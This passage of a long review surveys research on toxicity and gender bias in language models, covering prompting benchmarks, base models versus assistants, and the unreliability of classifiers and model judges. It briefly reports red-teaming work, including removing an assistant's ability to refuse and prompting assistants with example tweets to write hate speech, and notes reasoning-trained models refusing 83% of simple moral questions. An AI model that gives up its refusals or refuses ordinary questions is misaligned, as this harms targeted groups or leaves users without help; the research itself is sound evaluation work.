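CTRL-Wiki produced much less toxic text than the other models when it wrote without a prompt, but its toxicity probability was 0.44 on non-toxic prompts, close to GPT-2's 0.48, and 0.82 on toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising because, they wrote, the model had trained on "just Wikipedia". If that were right, it would be a serious problem for the claim that toxic data causes toxic output, because an encyclopaedia contains little abuse and the model would have had to get its abuse from somewhere else.

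However, their appendix describes CTRL as a single model that learned from Wikipedia, OpenWebText, Project Gutenberg books and other sources, with a code in front of each text marking its source. The Wikipedia code steers the model toward a style but does not remove what it learned from the other sources. CTRL had also trained on the corpus that supplied the prompts, so it may have seen some of the sentences it was completing.

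This probably happens because a model infers what kind of text it is continuing from the whole prompt. The Wikipedia code alone suggests an encyclopaedia article. When the code is followed by a dozen words from a page shared on Reddit, those words may outweigh it, and the model continues in the style of such pages.

The result therefore makes the claim about data more specific without refuting it. Without a prompt, a model's output roughly reflects the mix of text it trained on, or the part of that mix that a control code selects. When the model is given a prompt, its output reflects what it learned from similar text, even if that text was a small part of the corpus. A model trained on a corpus with a low share of toxic text can therefore still be abusive in particular contexts. To learn whether a model could become toxic without any toxic data, researchers would have to train one on clean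 text alone, and none of these five models was trained that way.

### Later base models and assistants

The models of 2020 were all base models. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 later models, including many assistants, in up to 17 languages. Its prompts come from whole documents instead of sentences, so they average about 400 tokens, and each model generated ten continuations of up to 512 tokens per prompt. The main measure, average toxicity, is the mean score of all continuations, so it does not rise as more are generated.

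Base models scored 0.281 on average, and assistants scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower. The method developers used to train the assistants on human or AI preferences made little difference. Individual models ranged from 0.078 for a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters to 0.328 for the base model Pythia-6.9B.

Pythia is a family of models of different sizes, all trained on the same data. Jain and colleagues found that toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. The data alone cannot explain these differences. Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic text is rare in the corpus and that only models above a certain size can learn it.

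More recent tests confirm the gap between base models and assistants. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested models from 2022 to 2024 with prompts from DecodingTrust, a set of trustworthiness tests that includes a selection from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Toxicity probability | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
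| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but that cannot be right. The Llama base model's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts is 0.84, and an average score cannot be higher than the average of the maximum scores. The percentages are presumably shares of prompts, as in the original test. Because of this uncertainty and the different selection of prompts, the 20% does not show that base models have improved since GPT-2's 48%. Comparing a base model with its own assistant is safer, and it shows a large reduction in toxicity, especially on harmless prompts.

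*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant with a copy from which the researchers had removed the ability to refuse. Removing it raised the share of harmful responses from 4.8% to 20.4% on English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, and from 5.8% to 19.0% on German ones. Much of the assistant's safety on this test therefore depended on refusals, and post-training had not removed its ability to write toxic text.

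Further post-training can also undo the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared assistants of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with versions trained further to reason step by step. On 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the ordinary assistants had an expected toxicity of 17.7%. This rose to 41.9% after training on written examples of reasoning and to 31.4% after reinforcement learning, but only to 20.3% for models that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Telling the models trained on written examples not to write anything toxic reduced their expected toxicity only to 40.9%.

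A model trained on programming problems also became more toxic, so it probably did not learn the abuse from the new training data. The training may instead have weakened the habits that suppressed it. The training also damaged the models more generally. Those trained on written examples answered almost no factual questions correctly and refused to answer 83% of simple moral questions. The pretraining corpus was the same before and after this training, so an assistant's high toxicity score does not measure how toxic its corpus was.

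Most assistants now do very well on the original prompts. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss models, lists scores between 0.0 and 4.2 for 20 open assistants, with 15 at 0.5 or lower. Its developers used a tenth of RealToxicityPrompts and replaced Perspective API with Llama Guard 3, a general classifier for unsafe content, and they warn that the results are not comparable with those from the standard version. Prompts about minority groups are harder. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about such groups, and reports that four assistants from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gave toxic responses 34% to 40% of the time.

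One assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, appears in three of these studies:

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Score |
|---|---|
| Sample of RealToxicityPrompts, scored by Llama Guard 3 (*Apertus*) | 0.4 |
| Non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.6% |
| ToxiGen prompts (*Cleansing the Artificial Mind*) | 39.5% |
| Toxic prompts from DecodingTrust (Zhang and colleagues) | 62.8% |

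A model's toxicity score is almost meaningless without the prompts, the classifier and the number of attempts used to produce it. The toxicity of the leading commercial models is also hard to compare. According to Kini and colleagues, the developers' reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cover safety and bias but not toxicity.

### Other languages

Jain and colleagues found that model output was more toxic in languages with less available text, although the differences were often small. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average toxicity of 0.197 in the languages with the most text and 0.216 in those with the least. For the largest BLOOMZ model they tested, the figures were 0.182 and 0.222.

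The toxicity of the corpora does not easily explain the results for individual languages. In mC4, a multilingual web corpus whose developers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist, Jain and colleagues found toxicity rates below 0.01% for nine languages, including Czech and Dutch. They had to translate toxic prompts into these languages because they could not find enough natural ones. Yet Czech was one of the two languages with the most toxic continuations, and Dutch was one of the two with the fewest. The models had trained on different mixtures of text, so mC4 is only a rough guide to their training data. The models may also have reproduced abuse learned from other languages, or followed the tone of the translated prompts.

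Newer studies of assistants find similar gaps. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tested assistants by asking them to write hateful tweets in the languages of Singapore, and Tamil and Malay had some of the highest rates of hateful output. But Llama 3.1 also did badly in Chinese, which has plenty of training text. Adding two example tweets to the request raised the rate to as high as 76.7%.

Safety training probably explains much of the gap. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference data developers use in post-training comes mostly from a few languages with abundant text, and that its protection carries over unevenly to others. The experiment with the Llama assistant supports this explanation, because the researchers improved the weaker languages without changing the pretraining. Before additional refusal training,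 the assistant had high rates of harmful responses in languages with little text. Training on English examples alone closed the gap on a translated version of RealToxicityPrompts, where the assistant then averaged 1.0% in those languages and 1.6% in languages with more text.

### What the scores reveal about cause

Some toxic continuations may only copy the tone of the prompt. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the toxicity of prompts and continuations in base models, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 in assistants. Gehman and colleagues also found that GPT-2 produces more profanity after prompts that contain it, although the correlation was only 0.17. Models learn this copying in pretraining, since a page that begins with insults usually continues with them, but a model could learn to match a prompt's tone without much abuse in its training data.

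Toxic output from harmless prompts, or from no prompt at all, is better evidence, because there is no abuse to copy. It shows that the base models could produce toxic language on their own, and the words very likely came from the training text. It is much less clear which text was responsible, or how much less toxic the models would have been without it. The ranking of GPT-1, GPT-2 and CTRL-Wiki suggests that more toxic data leads to more toxic output, but these models also differ in size, design and vocabulary.

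If a base model wrote nothing toxic in response to thousands of varied prompts, that would be evidence that it hadn't absorbed toxicity from its training data, and much stronger evidence than the same result from an assistant.

Gehman and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data by training GPT-2 further on the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, which reduced its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23. This shows that later data can change the output, but GPT-2 had already been trained on its original corpus, so the experiment can't show how it would have behaved if it had never been trained on the toxic pages.

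## How far automatic toxicity scores can be trusted

Nearly every toxicity figure in the audits and prompting tests is a count of texts that a classifier flagged. Let p be the true share of toxic texts, d the share of toxic texts that the classifier detects, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Then

measured share = d·p + f·(1 − p)

With p = 2%, d = 80% and f = 2%, the measured share is 3.6%, nearly twice the true one.

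Comparisons between models can be more reliable than individual scores. Suppose a classifier flags a fraction d of toxic texts and a fraction f of non-toxic texts, and these rates are the same for two models. The measured difference between the models is then (d − f) times the true difference, so a classifier that is better than chance shrinks the difference but can't create or reverse it. If the classifier makes more mistakes on one model's text than on the other's, it can create a difference or reverse one.

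### How Perspective API scores text

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service for moderating online comments. It scores a short text between 0 and 1 on each of several attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. Researchers mostly use the toxicity attribute. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as those so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would probably make someone leave a discussion.

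The version of Perspective API that Gehman and colleagues used was a neural network that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, it scored the toxic one higher 97% of the time.

Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. In an otherwise similar corpus where only 4% of texts are toxic, the odds of toxicity at any score are 24 times lower than in that dataset. A text that scores 0.5 then has a 4% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 27% chance. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is therefore a convention, and a text flagged by it isn't necessarily more likely to be toxic than not.

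RealToxicityPrompts also reports a manual check of Perspective, in which three of the researchers judged 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 passages written by GPT-2. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 passages, and the correlations with its scores were 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. With samples this small, the gap in agreement could be chance, but the drop in correlation probably isn't. Perspective therefore seems less accurate on generated text, which differs from the comments it was trained on.

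These agreement rates don't show how often the classifiers would be wrong on ordinary text. In a random sample where 3% of passages are toxic, a classifier that labeled every passage harmless would match people's labels 97% of the time. The high correlations suggest that the samples used to measure agreement contained a much higher share of toxic texts than 3%.

Perspective also scores each text without information about its author, its recipient or the message it replies to. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that it used only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation. If the limit already applied in 2020, the score for a whole web page reflected only its opening.

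### Harmful text without offensive words

Wen and colleagues tested how much a classifier misses when harmful text contains no openly offensive words. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, 311 remarks that people had written to provoke chatbots, and asked it for implicitly toxic replies. Three annotators, all students of English, labelled each reply as toxic or not. The researchers then ran five classifiers on the replies that people had labelled toxic:

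- Perspective API
- Moderation, a similar service from OpenAI
- a small model trained on ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written statements about minority groups
- a small model trained on BAD, a set of conversations in which people provoked chatbots
- Davinci003, an OpenAI language model that they simply asked for a verdict

For comparison, they ran the classifiers on toxic text from four older datasets. The table gives the share of toxic texts each classifier missed.

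| Source of toxic text | Perspective | Moderation | ToxiGen model | BAD model | Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with offensive keywords | 14.1% | 73.2% | 14.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| ToxiGen | 72.3% | 67.9% | 34.0% | 20.9% | 9.2% |
| Tweets from hate groups | 72.9% | 74.6% | 42.1% | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| BAD | 76.8% | 82.1% | 55.3% | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, on request | 96.7% | 96.7% | 75.1% | 64.1% | 58.5% |

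People judged 56.9% of GPT-3.5-turbo's replies toxic. Perspective caught about 19 of the roughly 569 toxic replies in every 1,000, so a researcher who relied on it alone would have put the toxicity rate at about 2%, plus any false alarms.

Part of this gap comes from different definitions of toxicity. The annotators also counted replies that agreed with a toxic remark or gave a biased opinion on a sensitive topic, and such replies may be polite. But a third of the toxic replies offended the user, which is what Perspective is meant to detect. Perspective caught only 3.3% of all the toxic replies, so even if every reply it caught was one that offended the user, it missed about nine in ten replies of that kind.

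Wen and colleagues asked for this kind of text, so their results show that the model can write it, but not how often a model does so without being asked. The miss rates of more than 70% on ToxiGen and on tweets from hate groups are more relevant to the audits, since people on the web write veiled abuse. Perspective probably undercounts it in both corpora and model output.

This could also distort comparisons between base models and assistants. If post-training teaches a model to avoid swear words but not insinuation, Perspective will detect a smaller share of the assistant's toxic text, and the assistant's score will fall by more than its real toxicity. These results don't show whether that happens in practice.

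Better training data can help classifiers catch much of the toxic text they miss. Wen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the BAD data plus 4,000 labelled replies, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from a version of Meta's LLaMA whose toxic text was even harder to detect. The new classifier caught 82.3% of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies, compared with 35.9% for the BAD model, and 78.7% of LLaMA's, compared with 9.8%. A version trained without any of LLaMA's replies still caught 71.6% of them, so the improvement extended to a model that had supplied no examples. The comparison covers only toxic text, so it doesn't show whether the new classifier also flags more harmless text.

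### Harmless text scored as toxic

Perspective's makers found that early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*). They traced this to the training data, about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

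Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly to the training data. They tested the retrained model on 77,000 artificial phrases, half of them toxic, that combined identity terms with friendly or hostile statements. The chance that a toxic phrase scored higher than a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, and accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding random passages did not help. The gain is modest, but it confirms that the imbalance in the data caused at least some of the bias.

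Dialect causes similar errors. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. The African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand it as harmless. They also trained their own classifier on 25,000 labelled tweets. It flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9% of those in White-aligned English.

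The human labels were part of the cause. When Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, the average answer was 0.55 on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average was 0.44 among people told the tweet's dialect or the author's likely race. A classifier trained on labels from people who lacked this information will learn their mistakes, however well it is designed.

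There may also be no single correct toxicity label for a classifier to learn. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

Errors of this kind are hard to notice when the same classifier is used both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that such a model scores well partly because it has learned the classifier's mistakes. Gehman and colleagues, for example, roughly halved GPT-2's toxicity probability by training it further on the least toxic web pages. They used Perspective both to select the pages and to score the result, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-2 avoiding harmless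 words that Perspective scores as too toxic.

Comparisons between languages are unreliable for a similar reason. According to research cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, and it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

### Scores that change when the service is updated

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 since 2020, and the number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

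In the meantime, Jigsaw had described a new model for the service, a single network that reads characters instead of words and handles many languages. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report that it outperforms strong alternatives, including on disguised spellings and tests of bias. The lower scores may therefore partly correct earlier false alarms.

An improvement to a scoring tool distorts comparisons between studies as much as a new error does. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although its outputs were the same. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of a detoxification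 method published a few months earlier, from 33.2% in the original paper to 23.6%.

Rescoring only the outputs causes a further error. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of the five models from 2020, toxicity fell. When they also rescored the prompts, it rose again, most of all for toxic prompts. The update had moved about 10,000 mildly toxic prompts into the non-toxic group. This raised the average for both groups, because the prompts left in the toxic group were the worst ones and those that moved were more provocative than most non-toxic prompts.

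Researchers can avoid these problems by scoring all models with the same version on the same day, but they will soon be unable to do this with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will close on 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a separate tool as one reason, and offers no help with moving to another.

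Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare new classifiers with it. But nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's output or to check an old result whose scores were not saved. Of the 223 papers using Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter pretraining data.

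No single replacement for Perspective has emerged. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw could. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight models, so researchers can keep a copy. However, both take a written definition of harm as part of their input, so results depend on how each team words it.

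### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general language model to rate toxicity. Wen and colleagues tested one general model, Davinci003, and it missed fewer of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies than any other classifier they tested. Newer models are far more capable.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent language models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, each of which 15 people had rated on a scale from 1 to 7. Another language model had written the sentences, and the researchers had removed the most toxic ones. On average, the models' mean ratings differed from the human mean by 0.16 points. The mean scores from the classifiers Perspective and Detoxify were 0.82 and 1.03 points below the human mean. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because the researchers stretched their scores onto the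 same scale. Those scores express how likely a text is to be toxic, as *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) notes, while people were rating how toxic it is.

A small average error can hide larger errors on individual sentences. In 83% of the set-ups that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried, the typical error per sentence was more than half a point. Changing only the rating scale moved the average by up to 0.93 points. The model GLM-5.3 ranked first in some set-ups and ninth in others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by about a third.

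Other studies find fairly good but imperfect agreement with human judgments. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's hate speech labels matched human ones for 86.4% of the texts in an existing dataset and 87.6% of 900 new texts. Most of its errors on the new texts were false alarms. It flagged 58 texts that people considered harmless and missed 19 that they considered hateful. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared six language models with a dedicated toxicity classifier in nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which the classifier tracked human ratings better than all six models.

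Automatic judges can agree well with human raters overall and still have systematic biases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated. Among comments that people considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or similar words four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. The model called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias.

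Such errors can produce a false finding. People say "you" more often deep in a discussion, where they are answering each other. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Yue and Vance did not find the bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so it may matter less for chatbots' answers than for web text and base models that imitate it.

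A model used as a judge may also be one of the models under test. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku to grade four models, including Claude Haiku itself, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own output. *TriEval* rejected Perspective because it could change or go offline, but a commercial model can also change or disappear.

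The most reliable remedy is to have people label some of the texts in every study. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research which found that fewer than 8% of studies using a language model as a judge had explicitly checked its judgments against people's. Yue and Vance use the model's labels to choose which comments people should rate, then use those ratings to correct the model's result. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false trend in 1.25 million comments.

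## Prompting tests for social bias, and whether models amplify it

Social bias is a matter of proportions, so researchers test for it by giving a model prompts that mention different groups and measuring how the continuations differ. A consistent difference shows that the model is biased. It is harder to tell whether the model is more biased than its training text, because the answer depends on which part of that text researchers compare it with.

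### Regard for six groups

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect, such as "XYZ was described as", and five about occupation, such as "XYZ earned money by". They replaced XYZ with a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person. For each group and each of these two contexts, they generated 500 continuations from the small GPT-2 and 500 from an older Google model trained on a billion words of news.

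They scored the continuations for regard, or how favourably each one portrays the person, because sentiment software is a poor substitute. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, although most people would think less of XYZ after reading it. The opposite error is also possible, since a sentence about someone known for kindness who died alone is sad but speaks well of the person.

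To see how much regard and sentiment differ, the researchers had three people label each of 360 generated sentences for both. The annotators saw "XYZ" in place of the group, so their own views of the group could not affect the labels. The researchers kept the 302 sentences whose majority label was positive, negative or neutral. Agreement on these three regard labels was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

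| Correlation with people's regard labels | Respect | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People's sentiment labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Sentiment software | 0.69 | 0.54 |

For sentences about respect, people's judgments of sentiment and regard nearly match, so most of the shortfall comes from the sentiment software. For sentences about occupation, even a perfect measure of sentiment would miss much of the regard, because people describe jobs in neutral words and the status comes from the job itself.

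Sheng and colleagues trained a regard classifier on 212 of the labelled sentences and ran it on the 6,000 continuations from each model. GPT-2's text was more negative about Black people than White people, and about gay people than straight people, in sentences about both respect and occupation. It was more negative about men in the sentences about respect and about women in those about occupation, where "prostitute" was a frequent completion. The gaps were smaller in the Google model, which was trained on edited news rather than pages shared on Reddit. Edited news may well contain less prejudice, but the two models also have different designs, so this is weak evidence about the data.

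The classifier is the weakest part of the study. It was tested on only 30 sentences and labelled just under 80% of them correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The prompts are also few and sometimes odd, since people seldom write "the straight person was known for". Each attribute has only two groups, so the study doesn't cover Asian or non-binary people, for example.

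Regard can also miss a stereotype. The annotation guidelines treat being a waitress as neutral. If a model made every woman a waitress and every man a truck driver, and annotators considered both jobs neutral, the regard scores would show no bias.

Sheng, Chang and colleagues confirmed the GPT-2 results with 1,000 samples per group in a follow-up, *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020). They also searched for short strings of nonsense words that, when placed before the prompt, would change the regard the model's output showed for a group. Some strings enlarged the original gaps and others reversed them. The size and even the direction of a model's bias therefore depend on the text around the prompt, so a figure from ten templates describes the model's behaviour only on those templates.

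### A definition of amplification

A claim that a model amplifies bias needs a measurement of the training data as well as the output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed a definition that later studies adapt. For an activity o and a group g, let c(o,g) be the number of times they occur together. The bias score is the group's share of the total:

b(o,g) = c(o,g) / Σ c(o,g′)

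where the sum runs over all groups g′. Amplification is the score in the model's output minus the score in the training data, taken for the group that is over-represented in the training data. In Zhao and colleagues' collection of labelled photographs, women made up 66% of the people cooking. When a trained model labelled new photographs, women made up 84%, so the amplification was 0.18. Suppose that for a second activity, driving, the share of men fell from 80% in training to 78% in the output. Its amplification would be −0.02, and the mean for the two activities would be 0.08. Across the 212 activities in the study, the mean was 0.05.

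These models always gave an image the highest-scoring label. This is enough to amplify bias, as is greedy sampling in a language model. If about half the photographs gave no clue to the cook's gender, and the model labelled all of those "woman" and the rest correctly, about 84% of its labels would be "woman".

A language model that picks words at random according to its own probabilities does not exaggerate bias in this way. But developers often lower a setting called the temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives "he" 80% and "she" 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes this to 88% and 12%. The output is then more biased than the probabilities the model learned, and setting the temperature to 1 would remove the difference.

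### Comparisons with the workforce

Most developers don't release their training data, so many studies compare a model's output with employment statistics instead of with that data. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had the small version of GPT-2 complete prompts such as "The woman works as a" 7,000 times each, and compared the jobs it generated with US labour data for 2019.

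For a given job, GPT-2's output was less segregated by gender than the real workforce. It overstated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they are under a quarter of workers, and understated it by 6.5 points where they are over three quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write more about exceptional cases, so the web has more about male nurses than their numbers would predict.

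But GPT-2 also gave women a much narrower range of jobs than they really have. The five most common jobs made up 41% of its answers for women, while the five most common jobs among working women in the US employ only 17% of them. "Waitress" alone made up 14% of the answers. GPT-2 therefore reduced one stereotype, about who does a given job, and exaggerated another, about which jobs women do. A study that measured only one of these would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose.

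*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four models released that year with ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. The models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she" as when it was "he", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he" as when it was "she". The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When the researchers added names that removed the ambiguity, such as "Mary, the doctor", accuracy was at least 97%, so the models relied on the stereotype mainly when the sentence didn't make clear who the pronoun referred to.

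Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' choices with employment figures and with a survey of how masculine or feminine people consider each job. For "he", the choices had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's beliefs and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.46. Models learn from what people write about jobs, so one would expect them to follow beliefs somewhat more closely than employment figures.

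The study also reports amplification for women, with the models choosing stereotypically female jobs for "she" more often than expected from either the survey or the employment figures. Part of this may come from the format, which asks for one person. A model that assigns a 70% probability to the nurse may therefore answer "the nurse" nearly every time. Consistent with this, the models gave the same answer in all three attempts 90% of the time.

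None of this shows that a model amplifies the bias in its training data. If the web underrepresents female engineers, a model that copied the web perfectly would still seem to amplify bias when compared with the workforce.

### Comparisons with the training data

OLMo, an earlier series of open models from the developer of Olmo 3, made it possible to compare bias in training text directly with bias in a model's output. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from OLMo's pretraining corpus and counted words for men and women in sentences that mentioned the job. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted the gendered words in its continuations.

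In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men, and the share of women was lower than in the US workforce. The base model mentioned women slightly less often than the corpus did, and its figures for individual jobs correlated strongly with those in the corpus. This pattern held at every sampling setting, including one that left the model's probabilities unchanged, so a low temperature cannot fully explain it.

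Thaler and colleagues measured amplification as the average change in women's share, which differs from Zhao and colleagues' definition. A fall in women's share would make the output less skewed for homemakers, who were 85% female in the corpus. But men predominated in most of the other jobs, so a lower share of women generally meant more bias.

A study of image generation gives good reason to doubt even this slight amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned images from the web. They generated pictures for 62 occupations with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and compared the share of women in them with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. The model seemed to move the gender balance 12.57 percentage points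 further from 50%.

Most of this came from a mismatch between prompts and captions. The prompts never mentioned gender, but about 60% of captions did, and people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, captions indicated gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men.

Their example of engineers shows how this creates false amplification. Women made up 40% of the engineers in images whose captions indicated gender and 10% in the others, or 25% overall. A model that perfectly reproduced the training data should generate 10% women when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Compared with the overall 25%, the model would seem to have added 15 percentage points of bias.

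Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts:

| Comparison | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't indicate gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't indicate gender | 4.35 |
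| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions used as prompts, only those that don't indicate gender | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure slightly understates amplification, because a caption such as "female mechanic" already specifies the gender to draw. The 2.05 figure is a fairer estimate of the amplification that remains, and it is about a sixth of the original figure. Still, someone who types a short prompt gets pictures that are more skewed than the training images as a whole.

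The same mismatch probably affects text. Thaler and colleagues' prompts don't mention gender, but some of the corpus sentences they counted do, such as those about "a female engineer". A closer comparison would use only passages in which the job comes before any sign of gender. The counting rules may add to the problem, because Thaler and colleagues discarded generated texts that contained words for both men and women. If 60 texts mention only men, 20 only women and 20 both equally, women's share is 30% with the mixed texts and 25% without them. Dropping such texts from the output but not from the corpus would create five percentage points of amplification.

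Prompts that name a group have a related problem. GPT-2 described 4% of Buddhist men as monks, and Kirk and colleagues calculated that if that share were accurate, every Buddhist centre in the United States would need more than 70 monks. But writers seldom call someone "a Buddhist man" unless his religion matters to the story, so the model may be following its training text quite closely.

The evidence that base models reproduce the direction of gender stereotypes in their corpora is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they amplify those stereotypes, but it is still correlational. Testing whether the training text causes the stereotypes in the models requires experiments that alter gendered text during pretraining.

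### Gender after post-training

GPT-2 and the first OLMo wrote more about men, but modern assistants mostly write about women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten assistants, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a character with a given job, and inferred the character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only 5.

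But the order of the jobs hardly changed. Jobs that people consider masculine still had the fewest women, and for all ten assistants the ranking matched people's beliefs better than it matched employment figures. For GPT-4o the difference was small, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for beliefs and 0.54 for employment figures.

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training, because 82% of the characters in stories by GPT-2 XL, a base model, were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) ran a better test in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, following a single model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, through three stages of post-training: training on written examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At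 each stage the model wrote stories about people in 15 jobs.

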